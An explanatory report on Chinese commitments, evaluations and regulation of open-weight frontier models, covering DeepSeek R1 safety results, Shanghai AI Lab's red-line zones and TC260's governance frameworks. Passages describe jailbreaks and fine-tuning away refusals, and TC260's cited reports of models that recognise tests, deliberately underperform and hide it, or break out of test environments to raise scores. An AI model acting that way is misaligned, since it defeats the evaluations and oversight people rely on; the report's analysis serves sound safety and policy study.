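# Chinese Labs and Regulators on Evaluating the Risks of Open-Weight Frontier Models

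## Open weights, safety tests and the commitments of 2024

Chinese companies publish many of the strongest AI models that anyone can download. A sufficiently capable model might help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or build a biological weapon, and developers can test for such abilities before release. Chinese companies, research institutes and regulators run these tests, and their views on whether a bad result should keep a model from being published have changed a good deal since 2024.

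### What publishing the weights changes

A language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well, and afterwards they encode nearly all of its abilities. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

Many companies that sell access to a model never release the model file. Users type into a website, or their programs send requests through an API (an interface that lets one program call another), and the company's servers return the answers. The company can therefore filter requests, keep logs, close the account of someone who asks for malware, and quickly change the model if people find a way around its refusals. These measures are called server-side safeguards because they run on the provider's machines, outside the model.

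An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. Chinese companies and most of the press call such models "open source", although the training data usually stays private. The download does not include the server-side safeguards. The company can delete its own copy from a hosting site but cannot recall the copies other people have downloaded, so the model stays in circulation even if someone discovers a danger after its release.

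Users can also fine-tune the model, which means briefly training it further on examples they choose. A hospital might do this to adapt a model to its own paperwork, but someone can also do it to stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. Fine-tuning needs only a tiny fraction of the computing power used in the original training.

The same properties also make open weights attractive. A university can study the model directly, a firm can keep its data in-house, and nobody needs the developer's permission to build on it. China also has an industrial interest in open weights. Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that researchers see the country weighing the security risks of open weights against its innovation strategy. Policy analysts warned that regulation might soon shift, because models such as GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, were quickly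 closing the gap with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

### Tests and release limits

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. For cyberattacks, evaluators might give the model hacking tools and a simulated company network, then count how often it gets from an initial foothold to control of the whole network without human help. For biology, they might ask it why a laboratory procedure failed, then compare its answers with those of experts.

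Testing whether a model has a dangerous ability is different from testing whether it declines improper questions. A model can refuse very reliably and still have the ability. The risk from an open-weight model depends on the ability, since a user can train the refusals away.

A release limit ties a test result to a decision about the weights. In a hypothetical example, a company commits to withholding the weights if the model, with its refusals removed, takes over the simulated network in more than one attempt out of ten. The consequence could be milder, such as delaying the release by some months or releasing the weights to vetted users only. However diligently a company tests, it has a release limit only if it sets both the threshold and the consequence beforehand.

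The one-in-ten figure is a capability threshold, because it describes what the model can do. A company could instead set a risk threshold, which states how much risk it will accept, for instance that a release must not raise the expected yearly damage from cybercrime by more than a given sum. A risk threshold is closer to what people care about but much harder to measure. A sensible compromise is to decide the acceptable risk first and use it to choose the capability threshold.

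Which risk to count is also debatable. Residual risk is the risk left after a developer has applied its mitigations, and for open weights, only mitigations that still work after someone downloads and retrains the model should lower it. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. If equally capable weights are already on the internet, another set adds little. That is a reasonable argument for publishing, but each successive company can make it by citing the previous company's release.

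### The companies and institutions

DeepSeek, a start-up, drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with its open reasoning model. The Qwen team at Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the open-weight Qwen models. Zhipu AI develops the GLM models and trades as Z.ai overseas, as China Daily noted in *Zhipu AI ramps up efforts for data privacy* (2026). Moonshot, a start-up whose backers include Alibaba, makes the Kimi models.

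Shanghai AI Lab is a state-backed laboratory that trains models and studies their risks. Concordia AI is a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes China's AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in September 2024. According to the preface of *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the committee writes it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator.

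### What companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The commitments were the first international pledge to bring a Chinese developer under something like a release limit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Zhipu alongside OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others.

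The commitments are voluntary. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an online archive of AI policy documents, gives the full text. Under the core commitments, a company assesses the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and checks whether the model has crossed or is approaching them. It explains how it will keep risk below the thresholds, and proceeds only if it judges that the residual risk stays below them. If no mitigation can achieve that, it undertakes "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

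Each company sets its own thresholds. It should take input from "trusted actors", including its home government as appropriate, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached the thresholds. They may be based on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people will use the model. Because companies have so much discretion, the most important promise is that every signatory would publish a safety framework containing its thresholds by the next summit, which took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Until a company does so, outsiders cannot know which thresholds its commitment not to deploy refers to.

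The 2024 commitments have no clause on publishing weights and mention them only as something to protect from theft while "unreleased". The signatories clearly did not take the commitments as a bar to open release, since Meta and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi both supported open models in statements accompanying the announcement. Still, putting weights on the internet is deployment on any ordinary reading, and the risk assessment has to cover how well the mitigations work and foreseeable misuse, which for a downloadable model includes fine-tuning. A company that took the wording seriously would therefore test its model with the refusals removed and withhold the weights if the result crossed its threshold.

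### Which Chinese companies signed, and what they published

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) reports that the organisers approached Chinese companies before the summit, and suggests that the low turnout did not necessarily reflect a lack of interest.

The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows one later addition of companies, dated 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. MiniMax makes multimodal models and character chatbots, and 01.AI is the open-source model company founded by Kai-Fu Lee. The additions brought the total to twenty companies, three of them Chinese. DeepSeek, Alibaba and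 Moonshot, three of the four developers introduced above, are not on the list.

None of the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) appears to have kept its promise to publish a safety framework. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tracks all twenty signatories on an undated page, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It lists twelve companies that had published a framework. Mistral, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute had not published one either, and IBM and Samsung had published documents that fell short of a framework or covered only on-device AI. Chinese companies were therefore not alone in missing the deadline, but most of the other signatories eventually published a framework.

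Sources conflict on whether Zhipu has published its framework. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risks, publishes a regular scorecard. Its *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), part of that scorecard, listed the framework as published, with implementation in progress. The next edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), lists it as "not published", based on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, and urges the company to publish a full framework. The later entry is more credible, and the 2025 one looks like an error. The later entry agrees with METR's page, and Zhipu had answered the institute's questionnaire for that edition, which DeepSeek and Alibaba did not.

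The index does not cover MiniMax or 01.AI. For those two the evidence is METR's undated page, and either may have published something since.

Zhipu has not published a safety framework, but the institute's reviewers credited it with some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents and called it more transparent than its Chinese peers. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, also signed the October 2025 open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely. On safety frameworks, however, the reviewers gave Zhipu a D-minus, the same grade as Alibaba, which had never promised one. It is hard to see any effect of signing the 2024 commitments in that comparison. DeepSeek, which had not signed either, got an F. It then published a risk-management framework in December 2026 that restricts releasing weights under certain conditions,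 as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

### The Chinese industry commitments of December 2024

On 24 December 2024, seven months after Seoul, seventeen Chinese firms, including companies that had not joined the commitments made there, endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments from the AI Industry Alliance. The alliance is a consortium with close ties to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) names eight of the seventeen: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Baidu, Huawei and the speech-technology company iFlytek.

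Companies make six pledges: to fund dedicated safety teams, test their models rigorously for safety and security, strengthen data security, secure their software and hardware, become more transparent and open to outside oversight, and advance research on frontier safety, particularly for AI agents and robots. The example given for testing is red teaming, in which people deliberately attack a model to find where it fails. Red teaming can include tests for dangerous capabilities, but Concordia AI's summary includes no requirement that companies test for any particular danger or publish the results.

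The Chinese pledge is more explicit about open source than the Seoul one. Singer points to a line on adopting appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives, an area where Chinese products compete especially well. "Appropriate" is broad enough that a company could satisfy the line with a usage licence and a page of advice for developers, or by keeping a dangerous model's weights private.

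Neither Concordia AI nor Singer reports any threshold in the commitments that would stop a release. Concordia AI finds the two pledges similar on transparency and basic safety research, but with more emphasis in Seoul on defining critical levels of risk. Singer sees a sharper contrast, describing the Seoul text as fundamentally about red lines, the levels of risk that nobody should cross, and what a company does when it reaches one. He tentatively suggests that red lines could have looked like overregulation at a time when the Chinese government wanted AI to lift economic growth and was still living with the effects of its pandemic-era crackdown on technology companies.

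The commitments have no binding enforcement either, but CAICT did ask the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying them out, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for safety evaluations. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and cited OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Both policies link test results to safeguards, so CAICT was evidently familiar with if-then rules. Pledges of this sort have turned into law before. Singer notes that recommendations and a self-discipline pledge from the same alliance in 2019 and 2020 became the foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

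Singer took the overlap between the two texts as a sign that more Chinese companies might join the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit. MiniMax and 01.AI joined days before the summit opened, but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. DeepSeek and Alibaba had therefore both promised to test their models, but had made no promise about withholding the weights if a test went badly.

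## Open releases and Shanghai AI Lab's red lines, 2025 to mid-2026

### DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a few weeks after it endorsed the Chinese industry commitments. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. *DeepSeek in Healthcare* (2025), a survey of the model's medical uses, records that DeepSeek put the weights online under the MIT licence. That licence lets anyone use, change and resell the model with almost no conditions.

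DeepSeek released R1 alongside R1-Zero and six smaller models. It trained R1-Zero by rewarding only correct answers and a fixed format. The smaller models were existing Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 samples generated with R1. DeepSeek applied its safety training to R1 itself. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company collected responses to 106,000 prompts, labelled each response safe or unsafe, and trained a second model to tell them apart. That model's scores then served as a reward late in R1's training. R1-Zero never went through this stage, so anyone who wanted a strong reasoning model without safety training could download it instead of trying to remove the training from R1.

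Alibaba began releasing its open Qwen3 models in April 2025 under Apache 2.0, a similarly permissive licence. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from Shanghai AI Lab, lists a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters as open and the flagship Qwen3-Max, with over a trillion, as proprietary. Alibaba has an obvious commercial reason to sell its best model, so the split is not evidence of a risk-based limit on release. The safety results for Qwen models discussed below come from DeepSeek and Shanghai AI Lab, not from Alibaba.

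### How safe R1 is without DeepSeek's servers

Outside researchers published safety tests of R1 within months. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (March 2025) found that DeepSeek's language models resisted blunt harmful requests well but were vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts that disguise or reframe a request so that the model answers it. Safety also differed considerably between Chinese and English. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (April 2025) found that R1 answered a substantial portion of unsafe prompts, seemed less safe than DeepSeek's earlier V3 model, and could write jailbreaks that worked on other companies' models.

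DeepSeek's own detailed evaluation followed in September 2025, when *Nature* published the R1 paper. DeepSeek tested R1 with and without what it calls a risk control system. The system compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If any match, it sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3 along with written safety standards, and V3's verdict determines whether the system withdraws the answer. This safeguard runs on the server, so the difference between the two results is a fair measure of the protection that a downloaded copy lacks.

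Guo and colleagues used six public benchmarks covering subjects such as discrimination, self-harm, fraud and dangerous instructions. They also wrote 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, had GPT-4o grade the answers, and checked a sample of the grades against human judgement. For the jailbreak test, they combined these questions with 2,232 templates, and for the language test, they translated the questions into 50 languages.

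| Test | R1 alone | R1 with risk control | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o (May 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six public benchmarks, average safety score (higher is safer) | 85.9 | 95.0 | 94.6 | 92.2 |
| Own questions, unsafe answers | 25.2% | 8.5% | 10.7% | 22.0% |
| Own questions with jailbreaks, unsafe answers | 85.9% | 4.3% | 26.2% | 30.4% |
| 50 languages, safety score (higher is safer) | 74.2 | 85.9 | 88.3 | 75.2 |

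On its own, R1 gave unsafe answers to about a quarter of the plain questions and most of the jailbroken ones. With risk control, the unsafe share stayed very low, mainly because the system rejected 87% of the jailbroken questions.

DeepSeek concluded that R1 alone has a moderate level of safety, comparable to GPT-4o. That is reasonable for plain questions and for the 50 languages, but hard to reconcile with the jailbreak figures. DeepSeek also wrote that R1 handles questions about crime exceptionally well, but this is true only of the hosted version. Without risk control, R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of those questions. R1 alone scored 35 out of 100 on HarmBench, one of the public benchmarks, but this looks worse than it is, because DeepSeek attributes the low score largely to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics.

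Guo and colleagues also concluded that open models, naming DeepSeek and Qwen, have a worse jailbreak problem than closed ones because local copies run without risk control. The explanation is sound, but the results only partly support the conclusion. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B gave unsafe answers to 29.7% of the jailbroken questions, about the same as GPT-4o and only slightly more than Claude. DeepSeek-V3 did so for 36.4%. R1 is the outlier, probably more because of something in its training than because it is open.

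These tests measured how often R1 gave an unacceptable answer, not whether the answer would help an attacker, so they were not dangerous-capability evaluations. DeepSeek acknowledged that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, and that the model's reasoning could make such plans more workable. It also warned that fine-tuning could compromise a public model's protections, but it did not fine-tune R1 to test how easily this could happen. The safety results cover R1 and V3 but none of the six smaller models.

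DeepSeek took most of the public benchmark scores from an outside leaderboard in April 2025, three months after publishing the weights, so those scores could not have informed the decision to release R1. DeepSeek may well have run earlier tests privately, but the paper gives no score at which the company would have held the model back. DeepSeek advised developers who build services on R1 to add a similar risk control system. An honest business might follow that advice, but it offers no protection against someone who downloads the model to misuse it.

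### From a threat scenario to a zone

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which links test results to decisions about deployment. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report from the lab the same month, applied the framework to real models. Liu and colleagues updated the report in 2026. DeepSeek later used the framework's red lines in the release policy of December 2026.

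Evaluators first break down how harm could occur into a deployment environment, a threat source and an enabling capability. The environment is where the model runs, including the tools and systems it can reach. The threat source is whoever or whatever causes the harm, such as a criminal or the model itself acting outside human control. The enabling capability is what the model would need to be able to do for the threat to succeed.

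This analysis yields two kinds of line. A red line marks an outcome that the framework treats as unacceptable. A yellow line marks a concrete threat scenario that could contribute to such an outcome, and works as an early warning. Evaluators then put each model in a zone for each area of risk:

- In the green zone the risk is manageable. The developer can deploy the model routinely and should keep monitoring it.
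- In the yellow zone the developer must strengthen its mitigations and control the deployment.
- In the red zone the developer must suspend development, deployment or both until it has adequately reduced the risk.

For example, the outcome to prevent might be an attack with an engineered pathogen, and the threat source might be a small group with some laboratory training whose experiments keep failing. The group runs a downloaded model on its own computers, where nobody else can see the conversations. The capability it needs is finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Shanghai AI Lab tested whether models could diagnose errors in biological protocols, because such help could lower the technical barrier to a weapon. It separately tested the models' knowledge of biological hazards and how readily they refused to share it. The lab could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone,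 and said that a firmer claim would need more detailed threat modelling.

Read literally, these zones are quite restrictive for open weights. Even the green zone involves continuous monitoring, which a developer cannot do on other people's machines. The yellow zone's controlled deployment probably means an API or access for vetted users, and an unrestricted download seems unlikely to qualify. A developer could not move a model from yellow to green by arguing that its marginal risk is low, because the zones depend on the risk of the model itself.

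### What Shanghai AI Lab found

The 2025 report covered eighteen models available by 10 July that year. Thirteen had open weights, including two from DeepSeek and six from Alibaba. Those weights were already public, so the results could not have affected the decision to release them.

| Risk area | What the lab tested | Zone in July 2025 | Updated in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Hacking exercises, and attacks carried out without human help | All green | Yes |
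| Biological and chemical | Protocol troubleshooting, hazardous knowledge, refusals | Yellow not ruled out for most | No |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting the opinions of people and of other models | Most yellow | Yes |
| Deception and scheming | Honesty under pressure, and deliberate underperformance | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Yes |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Pursuing a hidden objective during AI development | All green | Yes |
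| Self-replication | Setting up a working copy on another machine | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Yes |
| Collusion | Several AI agents committing fraud together | No zone given | No |

No model crossed a red line. The lab did not assign a zone for collusion because that risk depends on how many agents interact in society and cannot be judged from a single model's abilities. It also warned that newer models were gradually scoring worse on safety in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

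The persuasion result shows a wide gap between the framework and actual practice. Most of the eighteen models were in the yellow zone and only five were proprietary, so several of the yellow-zone models must have been open-weight. The framework required controlled deployment for models in that zone, but anyone could download these.

The green result for uncontrolled AI research is less reassuring than it sounds, because the test measured whether a model pursues a hidden objective while appearing to follow the intended one. A model could pass and still be very good at AI research, the ability that would matter if AI systems began to improve themselves.

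### The February 2026 update

For version 1.5, Liu and colleagues tested thirteen newer models, seven of them with open weights. Six of those seven were Chinese, including Moonshot's Kimi K2, Zhipu's GLM-4.7 and the open Qwen3 model. The team tested no DeepSeek models. One reason it gave for the update was the growing use of open models. In late 2025, they accounted for about a third of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

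The cyber tests became considerably harder. The lab added 17 scenarios to its set of simulated attacks, for a total of 32 environments. It also used capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. The exercises are a proxy for how much a model could help a human hacker, while the simulated attacks test whether it can carry out an entire attack alone. Models quickly solved exercises of low and medium difficulty but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished form). They typically succeeded on the first attempt or not at all, because they were poor at recovering from errors.

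The lab updated five areas, but not the biological and chemical tests. That is unfortunate, because the 2025 report was least conclusive in that area and the newer models were more capable.

Version 1.5 also tested mitigations, some of which would hold up better than others if a model's weights were published. In one, a model attacks a computer system while another repairs it, and repeated rounds made the repairs more successful. This strengthens the systems that an attacker would target, so it helps whether or not the attacker's model is open. Another mitigation, a training method, cut shifts in opinion under persuasion by up to 62% without reducing general ability. A downloaded model would keep the effect of this training, but the downloader could train it away. Written safety reminders gave agents only superficial protection, and anyone running a downloaded model can delete them.

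### How much weight the zones can bear

A zone is only as reliable as the effort that went into getting the model to show the most it can do. In the hacking exercises, Liu and colleagues gave the models a standard set of hacking tools in a sealed-off environment and let them act as agents, which is a much better test than asking questions about hacking. But a determined attacker could spend weeks improving the software around the model, for example by making it retry after every error, which these agents were bad at doing. The limits the lab observed may therefore be partly due to the set-up rather than the models.

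The more serious gap is that neither of the lab's lists includes a model that the lab had fine-tuned to comply. Every model listed is the version its developer released, with its refusals intact. This matters a great deal in the biological and chemical tests, because they covered the tendency to refuse as well as hazardous knowledge, and that tendency should count for very little in an open-weight model.

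The lab did use fine-tuning to study deception, and found that small amounts of flawed training data made models less honest in unrelated areas. A company that adapts an open model could therefore make it less honest by accident, and no test of the original weights would reveal the change.

Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI set the thresholds, which the lab called preliminary. The lab trains its own models but did not include them in the tests, and it had no stake in making DeepSeek or Alibaba look safe. The drawback of outside thresholds was that no developer had agreed to act on them. State-run testing was moving towards similar subjects. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its benchmark in February 2026.

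### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia AI built the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform to track models over time. It covers fifteen developers worldwide and four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* presents the platform's first results, for the third quarter of 2025.

The platform uses existing benchmarks to give each model a capability score and a safety score. The capability benchmarks test, for instance, whether a model can exploit software flaws or correct a biological protocol. The safety benchmarks test whether it refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks and answers honestly. A risk index combines the two scores, so a capable model with poor safeguards ranks as riskier than an equally capable one with good safeguards.

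Over the preceding year, the highest recorded index had risen by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biological risks, 17% in chemical risks and 50% in loss of control. Four models did better than human experts at troubleshooting biological protocols. One was OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the eighteen models Shanghai AI Lab had evaluated, and the result makes the lab's caution about the yellow zone look justified. Safeguards had not kept up. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than four-fifths of them, and 35% refused less than a fifth.

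Concordia AI found that the very best models were mostly proprietary, but that across the wider field open-weight models had similar capability and safety. Open models scored notably lower only in biological risks. It is unclear from the summary whether those lower scores reflect less capability or less safety, which would have opposite implications. The indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax jumped early in the year and then declined in cyber, biological and chemical risks.

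That decline may be less reassuring than it looks, because an index of this kind can fall just because a developer has trained its model to refuse more often. For open models, the capability score alone better indicates what a determined attacker could get, and capabilities were rising. In a year, the best score on a test of exploiting software flaws rose from 55.4 to 91.7, and the best score on a set of capture-the-flag exercises rose from 25 to 40.

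The same caution applies to the 2026 results. The headline finding for the first quarter, published in May in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter, was that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July and reported in August that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The new version may use a different method, so that rise may not be directly comparable with the 2025 percentages. The headline findings also do not separate open-weight models from proprietary ones.

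The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did make that separation for cyber capabilities. It found the most capable open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, Semafor reported. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats such a gap as time for defenders to prepare. It says two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had seen. If the lag held, open-weight models would reach a similar level between August and November 2026.

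## What Chinese regulators ask for, 2024 to 2026

No Chinese developer had to follow Shanghai AI Lab's red lines. The state has its own guidance on the same dangers, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has published every September since 2024. Each new version has been more explicit about what can go wrong once weights are public, but none of the three is law.

### Versions 1.0 and 2.0

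TC260 released version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. Geopolitechs likened it to a "toolbox" of principles and general countermeasures in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. In version 1.0, TC260 already warned that AI might help malicious actors obtain knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons, or might one day become self-aware and escape human control. Its advice to developers was general, and it did not yet treat open weights as a separate subject.

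Version 2.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, released on 15 September 2025, added open-weight models as a risk. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of these models. TC260 warned that flaws in a base model can spread to everything people build on it, and that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". The only countermeasure was to strengthen "the assessment of security flaws propagation" from such models. That may help with inherited flaws, but it does very little about criminals, who can retrain a model that has no flaws.

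TC260 warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" in the nuclear, biological, chemical and missile fields, and named extremists and terrorists as possible users. It advised developers to keep sensitive data from these fields out of training. This is one of the few measures in the framework that suits open-weight models, because it does not rely on the model refusing requests. Someone could still fine-tune the model on the missing material, but they would have to find it first.

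To prevent loss of control, TC260 wanted humans to keep the final decision and proposed "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. A developer can build such controls into a service it hosts, but it can't use them on copies of a model running on other people's computers. TC260 also called for a national system of AI safety assessment. Sheehan and Singer considered this important but noted that the science of measuring AI risks was still immature, in China and elsewhere.

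### Version 3.0

In version 3.0, released on 14 September 2026, TC260 compared the weaknesses of closed and open models. The developer of a closed model designs its safety mechanisms alone, so the rules are opaque and outsiders struggle to audit them. With an open model, people can remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms, and nobody can update or repair every copy. The committee acknowledged that a release is irreversible, but did not say which set of weaknesses was worse.

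The passages on cyberattacks are also more concrete. TC260 warned that attackers can now direct complex operations in everyday language and could build and spread weapons that attack autonomously. It also described agents that break into systems on their own initiative while pursuing a legitimate task.

TC260 cited reports of models that recognised an evaluation, deliberately performed worse and concealed this. It also cited reports of models that broke out of their test environment and into real external systems to improve their scores. The committee concluded that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations. This is a problem for anyone who wants test results to govern releases, because a developer could set a sensible threshold and still publish a dangerous model that had deliberately underperformed in testing.

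Version 3.0 still supports AI development. TC260 described promoting innovation as the first priority, and in the same passage called for work on shared rules for catastrophic AI risks.

### Grading risk by use

Version 1.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework raised the idea of grading AI systems but did not define levels. Version 2.0 introduced five, which SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk. The grade depends on where and how widely people use the system, and how intelligent it is. Version 3.0 keeps these three factors, gives the grading principles their own appendix, and calls for countermeasures that match the grade.

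The method works reasonably well for a finished application. A model that writes product descriptions for one shop would get a low grade, and the same model controlling part of a power grid would get a much higher one. But a company about to publish weights does not know who will use them, for what, or on what scale. It can measure only one of the three factors in advance, the model's intelligence. The grades are therefore a poor basis for limiting releases, and TC260 did not pair them with a test score above which a developer should withhold the weights.

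Sheehan and Singer report that TC260 wanted regulators in each sector to adapt the grades to their field. Ten days after publishing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal grading standard.

### Legal force

Ignoring the framework does not in itself break the law, but the framework can still matter in practice. 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a repost of a Chinese television interview, quotes the legal scholar Wen Yuheng, who called version 3.0 a yardstick that regulators can measure companies against. The interviewer added that it sets red lines for downloading and using open-source models. Those limits apply to users and don't cover a company's decision about whether to publish a model.

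Guidance from TC260 can also lead to stricter standards. Four months after version 1.0, the committee drafted a plan for the technical standards needed to implement it, and standards for labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. Concordia AI reported that TC260 set up a working group on AI safety in March 2026, led by Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. The lab's ideas could enter national standards through this group. The committee's priorities for 2026 included risk grading, agents and safety guardrails, but not the publication of weights.

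### What the binding rules cover

Chinese law is much stricter about public AI services than about model files. The main regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. It applies to companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities.

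Under a 2024 TC260 document, at least 90% of the answers sampled in this assessment should be acceptable, and the model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse. The assessment can delay a launch, but it mostly concerns content, such as politically forbidden material, discrimination and violations of other people's rights. Sheehan and Singer describe control of politically sensitive content as the main driver of China's binding AI rules.

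The Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, so on a plain reading, uploading weights to a hosting site does not trigger the assessment. Any chatbot the developer runs in China has to comply, as does any public service that another company builds there on the downloaded weights. A person who runs the model privately or abroad is outside the rules.

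Chinese law also does not require testing for dangerous capabilities. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* cites a remark by Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI law institute in Beijing, that Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red teaming. It relies mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and on timely reports to the government. A 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI, but according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, it created no new binding duties for developers.

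### CAICT's tests of open models

State-backed testers have examined open models for serious misuse. In July 2025 CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, assessed the safety of fifteen open-source models in programming tasks. Nine were Alibaba's Qwen models, four were Zhipu's GLM models and two were from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one model a controllable risk, three low risk, nine medium and two high.

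The tests covered accidental failures, such as faulty code, as well as deliberate misuse, such as writing malware. *AI Safety in China* summarised the full results, which CAICT published in November 2025:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Writing code from a description | Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without changes |
| The same task with advanced prompt attacks | Models refused less than 40% of requests |
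| Rewriting existing code for a malicious purpose | Models resisted 53.7% of the time |
| Explaining code | Some errors, with less potential for misuse |

The figure for working attack code is the most useful of these for judging an open release, because it measures what a person with little skill could obtain. The refusal rates are less informative about a downloaded model. CAICT did not report tests for help with biological or chemical weapons.

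CAICT also anonymised most of its results, so readers generally cannot tell which rating belongs to which model. This greatly limits the ratings' value, because the models were already public and a high-risk rating had almost no use left except to warn the model's users.

In the same report, CAICT gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term. It also observed that foreign evaluations concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws and values.

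CAICT added frontier risks to its benchmark in February 2026 but has been slower to change its testing. In the year's first results, which covered agents that run on users' devices, the agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse to carry out unsafe tasks. For the next round, CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publish results. The categories included coding models, smartphones and agents. Concordia AI found that these categories covered only part of the new benchmark, with no clear date for testing the rest.

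A second institute under the same ministry began building its own benchmark in July 2026. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists the benchmark's dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. None of these directly measures whether a model could help with a weapon or a major cyberattack.

### Xi's speech and the signs of tiered governance

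On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first time attending in person. He called on countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He also said AI must be secure, controllable and "always under human control", and ended with a call to keep refining measures against loss of control.

Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, read the line on open source as a restatement of existing policy, because China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative contained a very similar one. Some other observers took it as a decision to keep publishing models whatever the risks, but Sheehan had expected a stronger endorsement if Beijing were fully committed, given how much open models help China's appeal to other countries. He also cautioned that "controllable" has several meanings in Chinese policy, including the state's control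 over its own technology.

Other signs suggested that officials were considering limits. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) argues that Beijing is converging on a tiered system in which companies would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones in China. The commerce ministry had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. In late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster explained the tiered approach to a national audience.

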